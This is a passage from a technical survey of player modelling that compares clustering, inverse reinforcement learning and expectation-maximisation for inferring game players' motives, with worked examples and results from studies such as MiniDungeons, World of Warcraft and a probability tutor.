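Gow and colleagues interpreted the first LDA dimension as activity in combat and the second as caution. They applied k-means to the players' positions on both and obtained four types, which they named Hyperactive, Normal, Timid and Naive. The statistics gave slight support for two groups, but the researchers chose four because they wanted an interesting typology and four was the smallest number that made any use of the second dimension. Only three players were in the Timid group.

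### Why a cluster is not yet a motive

A third dimension from Rogue Trooper separated players by how they managed ammunition. Players at one end often ran low and fell back on the pistol, which never runs out. Many of them had not realised that a friendly character nearby would give them more ammunition, so Gow and colleagues suggested making the ammunition easier to find. A designer who thought these players preferred pistols might have added more pistols instead.

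Yu Xia, Gow and Lucas (2025) provide an even clearer case in *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS*. They recorded matches between 13 computer programs in *MicroRTS*, a small strategy game used in AI research. They trained a neural network to compress raw sequences of play, which avoided hand-picking features, and then ran k-means on the compressed versions. The clusters recovered the programs' identities fairly well, but some matches were grouped together because their records were alike for reasons unrelated to a shared goal. Programs that had crashed during recording were grouped with a passive program. Some matches by *mayari*, one of the strongest programs, were grouped with programs that moved at random, because one of its workers was blocked and kept shuffling back and forth. Another small cluster consisted largely of programs that an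 early attack had wiped out before they could show any style.

The centre of a cluster describes what players did, on average, in the situations they happened to meet, whereas a motive should also help predict what they would do in other situations. Two players with different rewards may act alike until the game puts them in a situation where those rewards favour different actions. Players may also act differently despite having the same reward, for example because only one of them has found the ammunition. The same log can also fit different states of mind. Yannakakis and colleagues give the example of a player who barely touches the controls, and who may be captivated or may be bored and busy with something else.

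### Agents with hand-set rewards

With procedural personas, the designer writes down a reward for each kind of player instead of inferring it from play. A learning program then learns to play well under that reward, and the researcher compares the resulting agent with people. In *Generative Agents for Player Decision Modeling in Games*, Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues (2014) did this with MiniDungeons, a puzzle game played on a 12-by-12 grid of tiles. The hero starts with 40 hit points. Each monster removes between 5 and 14 hit points, a potion restores up to 10, and treasure only raises a counter. The level ends when the hero dies or reaches the exit.

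Five personas each received a reward of 0.5 for reaching the exit, and four of them had one other source of reward or penalty. Each learned by playing every level 250,000 times. The researchers then replayed 380 games by 38 people, ten levels each, and checked at every step whether each persona would have made the same move. The best match was the persona that chose the same move most often.

| Persona | Reward besides the exit | Human games it matched best |
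|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 15 |
| Runner | −0.01 for each move | 29 |
| Survivalist | −1 for dying | 7 |
| Monster Killer | 1 for each monster | 29 |
| Treasure Collector | 1 for each treasure | 299 |

An agent that moved at random best matched the one remaining game. The Treasure Collector matched 63% of people's moves on average, compared with 43% for the random agent.

The experiment may have created the one dominant motive that this population appears to have. The screen displayed a treasure counter, and the researchers had promised a prize to whoever "did best" without saying what that meant. The Treasure Collector also played quite differently from the people it matched. It died in 169 of its 200 test games, since its reward contained no penalty for dying, and it averaged 48.9 treasures out of 70 over the ten levels, while 32 of the 38 people collected more than 60. The people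 presumably valued staying alive as well, if only to reach the next chest, but no persona's reward included both treasure and survival. IRL could estimate how much weight people put on each.

The personas also show that some levels reveal little about players' motives. On the second level, the Baseline, Runner and Survivalist all took the same short path to the exit. A researcher could not tell from that path whether players were in a hurry, afraid of monsters or just trying to reach the exit, even with data from many players.

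*Personas versus Clones for Player Decision Modeling*, by Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues, compared new versions of the personas, whose five rewards came from a designer's imagination, with clones, agents trained to reproduce a particular person's moves. The clones did only slightly better. Both kinds of agent learned on nine levels and were tested on the tenth, where personas agreed with 75% of people's moves and clones with 77%. When the researchers instead compared which monster, potion, treasure or exit came next, the figures were 62% and 66%. Even agents trained on the same playthrough they were tested against matched only 81% of moves, so the simple controller that all the agents shared probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. The result is encouraging for rewards with few terms, though the Treasure Collector was again the best match for 326 of the 380 playthroughs, and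 a more varied game would be a harder test.

In their 2014 paper, Holmgård and colleagues also proposed combining clustering with IRL. They would group players by how they differ from the personas, then adjust the persona nearest each group until it matched the group's centre. This would replace a designer's guess about the reward with an estimate that a designer could still read. In their experiments, however, all the rewards stayed as the designers had set them.

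### Five motives in World of Warcraft

Wang and colleagues fitted rewards to groups they could identify from the log, such as priests or guild members. The log records each player's zone and details such as level, class and guild. In their model, each action is to stay in the current zone or move to another, and a player may have anywhere from a few options to more than a hundred.

They took five of Yee's ten motivations and defined a feature for each. The last column gives the weights they estimated for the whole community.

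| Motive | How they computed the feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | The player's speed of levelling up, divided by the average speed in the log | 0.40 |
| Competition | Number of visits to battlegrounds and arenas, where players fight one another | 0.10 |
| Relationship | Proportional to time spent in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Number of recent visits to zones that involve teamwork: battlegrounds, arenas, dungeons, raids and zones under the control of the Alliance, one of the game's two factions | 0.16 |
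| Escapism | A weighted sum of the length of the recent session and the number of days in a row the player has logged in | 0.12 |

The estimation had two stages. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained five neural networks, one per motive. The network for motive i estimates Qᵢ(s,a), the total amount of feature i that a player would collect by taking action a in state s and from then on pursuing motive i alone. Training nudges Qᵢ(s,a) towards

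φᵢ(s,a) + γ max Qᵢ(s′,b), with the maximum over the actions b available in the next state s′.

This is Q-learning, which can work from recorded moves without building a simulator of World of Warcraft or asking players what they would have done in other situations.

In the second stage they looked for five weights θ that make the recorded moves look as sensible as possible. A move a is sensible if no alternative b has a higher weighted value. Since real players break this rule all the time, each recorded move gets a slack ξ, the amount by which it falls short of the best alternative. The weights solve

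minimise Σ ξ(s,a), subject to Σᵢ θᵢ (Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,b)) ≥ −ξ(s,a) for every alternative b

with no weight or slack below zero and the weights adding up to 1. Without the last condition, the program could set every weight to zero and declare all behaviour optimal. The objective and constraints are all linear, so this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with many recorded moves. There is no softmax policy here. A large mistake costs more slack than a small one, but the model assigns no probability to either.

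To compare groups, the researchers ran the same program on each group's moves. Players below level 50 put much more weight on advancement than players at level 50 or above. Warriors put more weight on advancement, and priests, whose spells mostly help teammates, put more on relationship. Guild members put more weight on teamwork and relationship than players without a guild, who put more on advancement and escapism.

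The model predicted players' next moves with 56.5% accuracy using all five motives and 45.9% using advancement alone, so the other four motives added about ten percentage points. This comparison is more informative than the one with the imitating classifier (31.0%), because only the weights differ. Adding small random errors to the weights of the full model reduced its accuracy to 52.5%. The researchers did not report whether priests' own weights predict priests better than the community's weights do. That comparison would have been the most direct evidence that separate rewards are worth having.

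### What the weights can mean

A small example shows what the linear program does with a mixed group. Suppose questing is worth 5 in advancement and 1 in teamwork, while a dungeon is worth 3 and 4. A player who chooses the dungeon needs no slack if the weight on teamwork is at least 0.4, and a player who chooses questing needs none if it is at most 0.4. If the log contains both players, the program sets the weight to exactly 0.4, where the two options tie at 3.4 and every choice counts as optimal. The answer is the same whether half the players choose the dungeon or nine tenths do. In a real log no single set of weights can make every choice a tie, but the program still fits one pooled reward, so the 0.40 for advancement can't safely be read as the share of achievers in the population or as the average player's taste.

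The size of a weight also depends on the units of its feature. Measuring guild membership in days instead of weeks would multiply the relationship feature by seven, and the program would fit a smaller weight as a result. Comparing priests' and warriors' weights for the same feature is therefore safer than comparing the weights for relationship and teamwork.

Because the weights cannot be negative, the model cannot represent dislike. A player who strongly dislikes arenas and a player who is indifferent to them both get a weight of zero on competition. Wang and colleagues observed that the weight on teamwork fell whenever the weight on advancement rose, and they suggested that players busy levelling have less time for group activities. That may be so, but part of the pattern arises because the weights must add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall.

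A deeper problem comes from adding up the five networks' values. Each network's values assume that the player will pursue a single motive for the rest of the game, and nobody can do that for five motives at once. Suppose a player cares equally about advancement and competition and must choose between two roads. One leads to a dungeon worth 6 on each motive. The other leads to a fork between a quest worth 10 only in advancement and an arena worth 10 only in competition. The player can take only one branch, so the fork is worth 5, and the dungeon, worth 6, is the better choice. But the advancement network values the fork at 10, assuming the player will take the quest, and the competition network also values it at 10, assuming the player will take the arena. Their weighted sum is 10, so a player who picks the dungeon looks mistaken under every possible set of weights.

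In general, the sum of separately optimised values is at least as large as the true value, and it overestimates the value of actions that keep incompatible options open. Wang and colleagues recognised that the sum is an approximation and trained another network on the combined reward before predicting moves. This can improve the predictions, but it doesn't correct the weights, which have already been estimated. The softmax method in the first section avoids the error by computing a new policy for each candidate set of weights, which takes far more computation in a game of this size.

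Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues took the groups from the log instead of inferring them, so a priest who loves fighting and a priest who loves company share one set of weights. Some of the group differences are also close to being built in. The relationship feature measures time in a guild, so it unsurprisingly matters more for guild members, and low-level players have more levels to gain. Wang and colleagues also point out that their model cannot distinguish a player who enjoys repeating quests from one who does not know how to level up faster.

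### Choosing the motives

A fitted reward can express only what its features cover. Wang and colleagues left out five motivations, and the most striking omission is discovery. The log records zones, so they could have counted the zones that a player enters for the first time. Without that feature, an explorer still receives five weights that add up to 1, spread over whichever motives happen to accompany exploring.

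The features they did include are indirect measures of motivation. An arena visit counts towards both competition and teamwork, so the two are hard to separate in a log with many arena visits. Long sessions may signal escapism, but anybody who loves any part of the game will have them. Relationship fits awkwardly with the actions in the model, because moving to another zone does not change how long a player has been in a guild. The network for relationship can learn only the association between zones and guild membership in the log. Holmgård and colleagues also note, about their much smaller game, that a designer who lists possible sources of enjoyment may miss some or pick the wrong ones altogether.

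In 2019, Wang and colleagues published a revised version of the World of Warcraft study that relies on weaker assumptions about players but depends more on the features. A recorded move no longer needs to have the highest weighted value. It only has to beat each alternative on at least one motive, or equal it on all of them. This allows for players with different weights, since any policy that passes such a test is optimal for some set of non-negative weights. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if one motive is defined inaccurately, their method tends to make larger errors than methods that fit a single weighted sum, because it cannot reduce that motive's weight to compensate.

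The revision reports an accuracy of 85.5%, which is not comparable with the earlier 56.5% because the revision counts a prediction as correct if the player takes the predicted action within five time steps, or about 50 minutes. Under this looser rule, imitation reached 36.0% and maximum-entropy IRL 54.9%, so the new method had a clear lead. Neither version reports the accuracy of always predicting that the player stays put, which would be a useful baseline when the log has one reading every ten minutes.

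### Labelled groups in other games

Interactive fiction is harder to model than movement between zones, because players discover their goals as the story unfolds. Rivera-Villicana, Zambetta and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Apprenticeship Learning for Player Modelling in Interactive Narratives*, applied IRL to an extract from *Anchorhead*, a text-based horror story with two endings. When they fitted one reward to all 36 recorded games by 23 players, the data were too noisy for the resulting policy to reach either ending. They therefore split the games by the ending reached, and separately by players' scores for experience, familiarity with the game, persistence and fondness for exploring.

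Their method plans only a few steps ahead, which suits players who do not know what is coming. They scored each policy by dividing the number of plot points it shared with a human game by the number that appeared in either. The average score was 0.60 for players who reached the first ending and 0.23 for those who reached the second, which requires a more specific sequence of actions. It was 0.30 for explorers and 0.29 for non-explorers. Rivera-Villicana and colleagues compared each policy only with games from its own group, so the scores do not show whether the explorers' policy resembles explorers more than other players. The results for experienced and non-persistent players are identical to three decimal places, as are those for explorers and inexperienced players, so some groups may have contained the same games under different labels.

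Another way to use labels is to infer a reward from each match and then test whether the rewards predict the group. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, simulated 36 battles in which one side had orders to assault, flank or fall back. The soldiers were computer-controlled, so the true strategy was known. A classifier identified the strategy in 72% of matches from the inferred reward and in 61% from a summary of the behaviour. This fits the idea that rewards capture purpose better than actions do, but the difference is about four matches out of 36.

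Rucker and colleagues also clustered the rewards without using the labels. One cluster contained 82% of the retreats, and another contained 80% of the assaults and flanking attacks. A third cluster, of seven matches, mixed all three strategies. These were the matches in which the two sides had started very close together and many soldiers had died before they could carry out any plan. Grouping by inferred reward produced the same kind of accidental cluster as grouping by behaviour did in *MicroRTS*.

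*Scouting By Reward* (2026) describes a system for recruiting esports players that learns a separate reward for each professional, so each group is one person. A program learns to distinguish that professional's play from other play, and its score is the reward used to rank candidates. A team that wants someone who plays like a particular star can use this score directly. However, the score measures resemblance and, unlike the five weights, is not divided into readable motives.

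### Player modelling in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has become much better at predicting and imitating players than at establishing what they want. In their survey of AI for games, Luo and colleagues distinguish predicting a move, inferring a preference, estimating an experience and simulating a player, and say that each needs a different kind of evidence. They count validated player modelling among the less established parts of the field. Predicting moves is the easiest of the four tasks to check. For example, the chess model Maia4All can adapt to one person from 800 positions (about 20 games). This raises its accuracy on that person's moves from about 51.4% to 53.2%, and the model does not need to represent the person's motives to do it.

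Language models now assign player types as well. Luo and colleagues describe a match-three puzzle game in which a language model sorted players into coarse types and the developers evaluated levels personalised for each type. They note that success with the levels would not show that the types were right. Another system, Beyond Asking, infers profiles from observed behaviour and was tested on artificial players with known traits and on 12 people in an exploratory pilot.

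*UBCL* (Cilan and Özgövde, 2026) trains a single agent to play in many styles without human data or any model of motives. The user specifies six numbers, such as the share of the score that should come from kills and how much of the map to cover, and the agent tries to match them. To imitate a person, the user calculates the same numbers from that person's games. This is convenient for replacing a player whose connection has dropped. But like other descriptions of behaviour, the numbers may stop fitting that person once the designers change the game.

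An earlier system, CARI, takes reward weights as input, so the same agent can play as a fighter, an explorer or anything in between. Cilan and Özgövde object that CARI cannot imitate a given person, because nobody knows that person's weights. IRL could estimate the weights, but Cilan and Özgövde add that IRL needs large collections of human play, which are expensive to gather.

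## Fitting several rewards when the groups are unknown

No log records which players love fighting and which love exploring, though the World of Warcraft log does record every character's class and guild. To fit one reward per player type, a researcher therefore has to work out the groups and the rewards together. The usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which Babeš-Vroman and colleagues were the first to apply to this problem. EM starts from guessed rewards, sorts the players by those rewards, refits the rewards to the resulting groups, and repeats.

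### The algorithm step by step

The researcher decides on a number of types, K, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Initialise. Give each type k some reward weights θₖ and a share ρₖ of the population. Babeš-Vroman and colleagues drew both at random.
2. Compute responsibilities. For each trajectory τᵢ and each type k, calculate the probability that the trajectory came from that type: zᵢₖ = ρₖ P(τᵢ|θₖ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ P(τᵢ|θⱼ).
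3. Refit the rewards. For each type, find the weights θₖ that maximise Σᵢ zᵢₖ log P(τᵢ|θₖ).
4. Update the shares. Set ρₖ to the average of type k's responsibilities over all N trajectories.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle, or for a fixed number of rounds.

Here P(τᵢ|θₖ) is the product of the softmax probabilities πₖ(a|s) of the actions in the trajectory. Step 2 is the E step, and steps 3 and 4 are the M step. If each player keeps the same type across trajectories, i can index players instead of trajectories.

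The method sorts players into types by degree. With two types, a player whose responsibility for the fighter type is 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a player when the researcher refits the fighters' reward and as 0.3 of a player for the explorers' reward.

### Why the refit is ordinary IRL

The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood of the whole log, which adds up log Σₖ ρₖ P(τᵢ|θₖ) over the trajectories. It is awkward to maximise directly, because the logarithm sits outside a sum that contains every type's weights at once. However, the logarithm of a weighted average is never below the weighted average of the logarithms. For any zᵢₖ that are positive and add up to 1 across the types, it follows that

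log Σₖ ρₖ P(τᵢ|θₖ) ≥ Σₖ zᵢₖ log(ρₖ P(τᵢ|θₖ) / zᵢₖ)

Summed over the trajectories, the right-hand side has three parts:

Σ zᵢₖ log ρₖ + Σ zᵢₖ log P(τᵢ|θₖ) − Σ zᵢₖ log zᵢₖ

As long as the responsibilities stay fixed, the last part is a constant. The first part contains only the shares, and it is largest when each share equals the average responsibility, which gives step 4. The middle part splits into K separate sums, one per type. The sum for type k is

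Σᵢ zᵢₖ Σ log πₖ(a|s), with the inner sum over each state and action in τᵢ

This is the log-likelihood of maximum-likelihood IRL with a weight on each trajectory. Any program that can fit one reward to weighted trajectories can therefore refit the types one at a time. Feature matching still holds in the maximum-entropy model, where each type's predicted feature counts equal the average counts in the log, weighted by that type's responsibilities.

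The same inequality explains why the likelihood of the log never falls from one round of EM to the next. The two sides are equal when the zᵢₖ are the responsibilities from step 2. Steps 3 and 4 then raise the right-hand side, so the left-hand side must rise at least as much. The likelihood may still stop rising before it reaches its highest possible value.

### Fighters and explorers again

The quest example is small enough to follow EM by hand. In this version, a very large population is half fighters with weights (4, 0) and half explorers with weights (0, 4). Each player chooses three times among Fight, Explore and Mixed, and the log records each player's three choices. EM starts with weights (1, 0) for the first type, (0, 1) for the second, and equal shares. Because the setup is symmetrical, the second type's weights always mirror the first's, and the shares stay at one half.

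The Mixed quest is equally probable under both rewards, so a player's probable type depends only on how many more times they chose Fight than Explore. At the starting weights, each extra Fight multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by e, or about 2.7. A player who chose Fight three times belongs to the first type with probability 95%, one who chose Fight twice and Mixed once with probability 88%, and one who chose each quest once with probability 50%.

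Multiplying each player's choices by these responsibilities gives the first type's share of the log: 75.9% Fight, 7.6% Explore and 16.5% Mixed. Two equations then determine its new weights:

θ₁ − θ₂ = log(0.759 / 0.076) ≈ 2.30

0.6θ₂ − 0.4θ₁ = log(0.165 / 0.759) ≈ −1.52

Their solution is about (−0.7, −3.0). The table follows the first type through four rounds.

| Round | Fight | Explore | Mixed | New weights | θ₁ − θ₂ |
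|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 75.9% | 7.6% | 16.5% | (−0.71, −3.01) | 2.30 |
| 2 | 81.4% | 2.0% | 16.5% | (3.14, −0.56) | 3.70 |
| 3 | 81.9% | 1.5% | 16.5% | (3.95, −0.03) | 3.98 |
| 4 | 82.0% | 1.5% | 16.5% | (4.00, 0.00) | 4.00 |

The detour in the first round is a milder case of the problem with the pooled reward. The sorting is still poor, so some explorers' choices count towards the first type, and Explore makes up 7.6% of that type's choices instead of a true fighter's 1.5%. The gap between the two weights can therefore be only 2.3. Weights of (2.3, 0) would give the Mixed quest 27% of choices, but its actual share is 16.5%. As before, the fit can reduce Mixed's share only by lowering both weights. Lowering both by one reduces Mixed's reward by just 0.2 relative to the other quests, so the fit has to lower them by three.

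After one round, the fitted weights wrongly imply that fighters dislike fighting. But the responsibilities depend only on the gap between the two weights, which more than doubled in that round. In the second round, a player with two Fights and one Mixed has a 99% probability of belonging to the first type. Most of the stray explorers drop out of that type, and the weights jump close to their correct values.

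EM can separate the types here only because each player chose more than once. With a single choice per player, each refit would return the same gap used to sort the players. The gap would therefore stay at 1, and EM would settle after one round on weights of about (−3.5, −4.5) and their mirror image. These two rewards are wrong, but together they reproduce the three shares perfectly. With repeated choices, EM can also use the fact that players who fight once tend to fight again.

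EM also works only if the types differ at the start. If both types start with the same weights, every responsibility is one half, both refits give the pooled reward of (−4.6, −4.6), and the next round changes nothing.

### Puddles and reckless drivers

Babeš-Vroman and colleagues first tried the full algorithm on their five-by-five grid with puddles. One simulated expert always walked around the puddles on the way to the goal, and another ignored them. The log contained five trajectories from the first expert and seven from the second. The researchers set K to 5 to allow more groups than there were experts, and ran the algorithm for ten rounds.

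EM returned five rewards, but they produced only two distinct policies, one for each expert. The researchers matched the policies to the experts by hand. After just one round, the algorithm gave one clear trajectory a high probability of coming from the careful expert and another clear trajectory a very low probability. It gave a third trajectory, which came from the careless expert, a 30% probability of coming from the careful one. That uncertainty is appropriate, since someone who ignores puddles will sometimes avoid them by chance.

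The second experiment used a simulated three-lane highway with an off-road lane on each side. The driver could steer left, steer right or stay in lane, and the reward features were speed, collisions and off-road visits. One person acted out four styles:

| Style | Other cars | Off-road lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | avoids them | avoids them |
| Student | avoids them | does not mind them |
| Demolition | hits every one | avoids them |
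| Nasty | hits every one | does not mind them |

After ten rounds of EM with K = 6, the researchers gave the program a new stretch of driving in the Student style and asked it to drive as that driver would want. They scored its driving by the Student's reward. The program did much better with the EM rewards than when it learned from the new stretch alone or when it fitted one reward to the new stretch and all the earlier driving combined. Since the same person drove throughout, differences in ability between drivers cannot explain the result.

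In *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Vroman (2014) reran the experiment with three 60-step trajectories per style and K = 5, and measured how much value the program lost compared with the Student's own policy. Step 3 can use any IRL method, so she tried seven.

| Method | Value lost |
|---|---|
| EM with maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.32 |
| EM with maximum causal entropy | 0.44 |
| EM with LPAL, based on linear programming | 1.37 |
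| One reward for all the data | 1.45 |
| EM with four other methods | 1.50 to 1.78 |

Four of the seven EM versions did worse than pooling. The two that clearly succeeded used methods that maximise likelihood, as the derivation above requires. If step 3 uses another method, the rewards are not guaranteed to improve from round to round, so splitting the data into types can give worse results than pooling. But the test covered only one of the four styles, and pooling may do better or worse on the others.

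### Acting for a new player

Once EM has fitted the types, sorting a newcomer takes only step 2. The population shares serve as starting probabilities, and each action the newcomer takes shifts them. Suppose a companion character has reached probabilities pₖ for the K types and must now decide how to help. Babeš-Vroman and colleagues propose adding up the types' rewards, weighted by these probabilities, and acting optimally for the sum:

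r′(s,a) = Σₖ pₖ rₖ(s,a)

The reason is that the value of a policy is linear in the reward. Let f(s,a) be how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. The policy is worth Σ f(s,a) rₖ(s,a) to a player of type k. Its expected worth, when the type is uncertain, is

Σₖ pₖ Σ f(s,a) rₖ(s,a) = Σ f(s,a) Σₖ pₖ rₖ(s,a) = Σ f(s,a) r′(s,a)

The policy with the highest expected worth is therefore the optimal policy for r′.

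In the quest example, a companion with no information about the newcomer uses the weights (2, 2) and picks the Mixed quest, worth 2.4 to either type. If the newcomer then chooses Fight once, the probability that they are a fighter rises to 98%, and the weights become (3.93, 0.07). The companion switches to Fight because the probability is above 60%. If the newcomer chooses Mixed instead, the probability doesn't change, and the companion stays with Mixed.

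The sum is still a poor description of the player. When the types are equally likely, it is the mean reward, which greatly overestimates how often players choose Mixed. To predict the newcomer's next move, we still need a mixture of the types' softmax policies, now weighted by the probabilities pₖ. Similarly, a doctor who cannot tell which of two infections a patient has may sensibly prescribe a drug that works fairly well against both, without believing the patient has a blend of the two.

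### What the sum takes for granted

Like the mean reward, the sum treats a unit of reward as equal for every type, even though the scale of each type's inferred reward depends on how noisy its choices are. Suppose fighters care about their quests as much as explorers do but choose twice as erratically. IRL would give fighters the weights (2, 0), and at even odds the sum would become (1, 2). Explore would be worth 2, Mixed 1.8 and Fight 1, so the companion would take the newcomer exploring because explorers choose more consistently.

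If players made no mistakes at all, their behaviour would not fix the scale even to that extent, because any positive multiple of a reward that explains an optimal policy also explains it (*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, 2012). In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) rescale all rewards to a standard size and separately estimate a temperature, which measures how randomly a player chooses. Their model allows every combination of reward and temperature, and they fit these combinations with a version of EM. This keeps erratic players from looking indifferent. But a companion that added up the standardised rewards would assume that all types care equally strongly overall, which cannot be confirmed from a log of choices.

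The shaping ambiguity, by contrast, is harmless here, but only until the designers change the game. Adding a potential-based shaping term to one type's reward changes the total from a given starting state by the same amount under every policy, so the ranking of policies under the sum doesn't change.

The sum also gives only averages. For a newcomer who is a fighter with probability 70%, Fight has a higher expected value than Mixed (2.8 against 2.4), but three in ten such newcomers will get nothing from it. A studio that worries about losing players might prefer Mixed, which suits everybody tolerably. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that maximising expected return may not be enough when safety matters, and instead looks for policies that are very likely to be close to the best. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*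 (2026) compares a policy that maximises the average over all plausible rewards with a cautious one that maximises the average over the worst tenth.

The rule also leaves out what the companion could learn by offering a quest and watching the response. More information is valuable only when it could change the decision, as *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* also notes. If a newcomer is a fighter with probability 90%, a companion that follows the sum will pick Fight, and more certainty would not change that choice.

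### When EM settles on the wrong answer

EM improves the likelihood in each round, but it may end at a local optimum, where no small change helps although a very different set of rewards would fit better. Long trajectories can make this worse. If each of 100 actions is 10% more probable under one reward than under another, the whole trajectory is almost 14,000 times as probable under the first. The first round can therefore assign players to types with near certainty even from a random start, and the refit then adapts each reward to whichever players happened to be assigned to it.

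Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found an even more troublesome case, in which several solutions have nearly the same likelihood but very different rewards. Running EM many times and keeping the most likely result, the standard precaution, may not help much then. They suggest starting EM from a better place:

1. Compute the feature counts of every trajectory.
2. Group the trajectories with an ordinary clustering method such as k-means.
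3. Give each cluster a starting reward, either by fitting IRL to the cluster or simply by using its average feature counts as the weights.
4. Run EM from there.

Using average counts as weights gives a cluster that fights often a high weight on fighting, which may be enough to start EM. In the quest example, one can instead sort players by whether they chose Fight or Explore more often, split the ties evenly and fit a reward to each group. The first type then starts at about (4.1, 0.1), and EM corrects it only slightly.

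Snoswell and colleagues prove that such a start is good when the types are well separated in their feature counts. Most of a type's possible trajectories must be typical of it. For any typical trajectory τ of type k, another typical trajectory τₐ of the same type, and any trajectory τ_b that the type would not produce, they require

f(τ)·(f(τₐ) − f(τ_b)) ≥ d

for some margin d above zero. If f(τ) serves as a set of reward weights, τₐ must then earn at least d more than τ_b. A type's typical trajectories must also lie close together, and the clustering method must put most trajectories in the right cluster. Under these conditions, the first round of EM changes the responsibilities only slightly. The bound on the change shrinks exponentially as d grows, down to a floor set by the clustering errors.

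The theorem guarantees that such a start is "near-optimal" only in the sense that it is close to a point where EM stops changing its estimates. That point may not be close to the true rewards. The evidence that the warm start leads to better rewards comes from experiments.

One of these used ElementWorld, a randomly generated grid in which a walker crosses from bottom to top through lanes of elements such as water, dirt and grass. Each of the three types of walker prefers one element, with a penalty of 1 per step on it and 10 per step on the others. The researchers did 100 runs, each with 100 trajectories for fitting and 100 for testing.

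| Start | Rounds of EM | Seconds | Negative log-likelihood | Clustering error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clusters, average counts | 5.1 | 22 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Clusters, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 33 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels | none | | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Lower numbers are better throughout, and the reward error measures the value lost by acting on the learned rewards. Started from clusters and fitted rewards, EM did about as well as a method that knew the true labels. Starting at random made the likelihood only about 2% worse but the reward error 80% higher. The errors varied considerably between runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the reward errors just overlap, so the savings in time are much clearer than the difference in reward error.

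The other experiment used GPS records of taxis in Porto, on a road network with 292,604 segments. Snoswell and colleagues fitted three types to 1,000 trips at a time. Fitting took an average of 198 minutes from a random start, 68 minutes from clusters with fitted rewards, and 243 minutes from average counts. The researchers attribute the slowest result to the drivers' trips not falling into distinct clusters. The likelihoods and rewards were much the same whichever start they used. About 85% to 90% of drivers preferred roads with higher speed limits, while the rest differed in the districts and road types they preferred.

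The two experiments suggest that the warm start works best where players are already fairly easy to distinguish by their behavior. It also has the weaknesses of clustering. Where feature counts mostly reflect which part of the level a player was in, as in Rogue Trooper, the starting clusters may correspond to locations rather than types of player.

### The cost of several rewards

A refit takes two lines of arithmetic in the quest example, but in a game with many states, each candidate set of weights requires planning through the whole game to compute a new softmax policy. With three types, 50 candidates per refit and 20 rounds of EM, this planning would have to be done 3,000 times. Snoswell and colleagues reduced the work in the taxi study by stopping each refit after 50 evaluations of the likelihood. Stopping early is valid because each round of EM only has to improve the weights, not find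 the best possible ones.

To reduce the computation that planning requires, some economists estimate directly from the data how often people take each action in each state. They then use these conditional choice probabilities (CCPs) to calculate future value without solving the whole decision problem. Arcidiacono and Miller (2007), in *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, observed that many economists thought such estimators could not handle hidden types. The published version of that work, Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, combines CCP estimation with EM. The method was fast and precise in the paper's simulations, and it allows types to stay fixed or to change over time according to a Markov chain.

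Chen and colleagues, who carried out the cola study, build on this method. Their algorithm, EM-NPL, computes responsibilities and shares just as in steps 2 and 4. The refit is different. For each type, the algorithm keeps a current estimate P(a|s) of its choice probabilities, and for each feature φₗ it solves

Wₗ(s) = Σ P(a|s) [φₗ(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) Wₗ(s′)], with the outer sum over actions a and the inner sum over next states s′

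Wₗ(s) is the amount of feature l that a player of this type will collect from state s onwards if the type goes on choosing as it does now. The value of being in a state is then

V(s) = θ₁W₁(s) + … + θ_d W_d(s) + W₀(s)

where W₀ accounts for the randomness in the choices. None of the W's depend on θ, so the algorithm computes them once per round, and trying out new weights takes only multiplication and addition. After the refit, the algorithm updates the choice probabilities to agree with the new weights.

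The World of Warcraft study also added up a separate value for each feature, but it calculated each value as if the player would pursue only that feature. In EM-NPL, all the W's are calculated for the same future behaviour, so their weighted sum is the true value of that behaviour. At a fork in the road, the sum therefore includes only the rewards the player can collect.

A computer solves the equations for W by repeated approximation. Chen and colleagues also prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, stopping after even a single step of approximation per round leads to exactly the same final estimates as a full solution, because each round resumes where the last one stopped. In simulations with one decision-maker, stopping early saved between 7% and 26% of the computing time. On the cola data, the computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of types, and a model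 with ten types took 4.8 minutes on average.

Economists also worry that logs often start partway through play, a problem the IRL studies above leave aside. If the first record shows a player deep in the caves, that suggests the player likes fighting, since fighters spend more time there. Step 2 leaves this evidence out because it multiplies only the probabilities of actions. Chen and colleagues include the probability that each type would be in the first recorded state, assuming that behaviour had settled into a steady pattern before the log began. The problem doesn't arise if the log starts when players create their accounts, because everyone begins in the same place.

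### Students choosing how to learn

In *Student Subtyping via EM-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used EM to group 127 college students by their apparent goals. Each student spent about two hours with a computer tutor for probability. At each of roughly 400 steps, the student either solved the step or asked the tutor to show the solution. The researchers described the situation at each step with 142 features, such as problem difficulty and the total number of hints requested, and compressed these into 432 states.

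They first tested their program on three simulated tasks where they knew the answer. It sorted the trajectories perfectly in two and with 96% purity in the third, in which a car either climbs a hill or parks in the valley below. The missorted trajectories came from cars that had backed up to gain momentum for the climb and so looked as if they were heading for the valley.

On the student data, the program stopped at three types. The table shows the averages for each type. Learning gain is the improvement from the first test to the last, as a percentage of the largest possible improvement.

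| | Learning-oriented | Efficient-oriented | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 50 | 64 | 13 |
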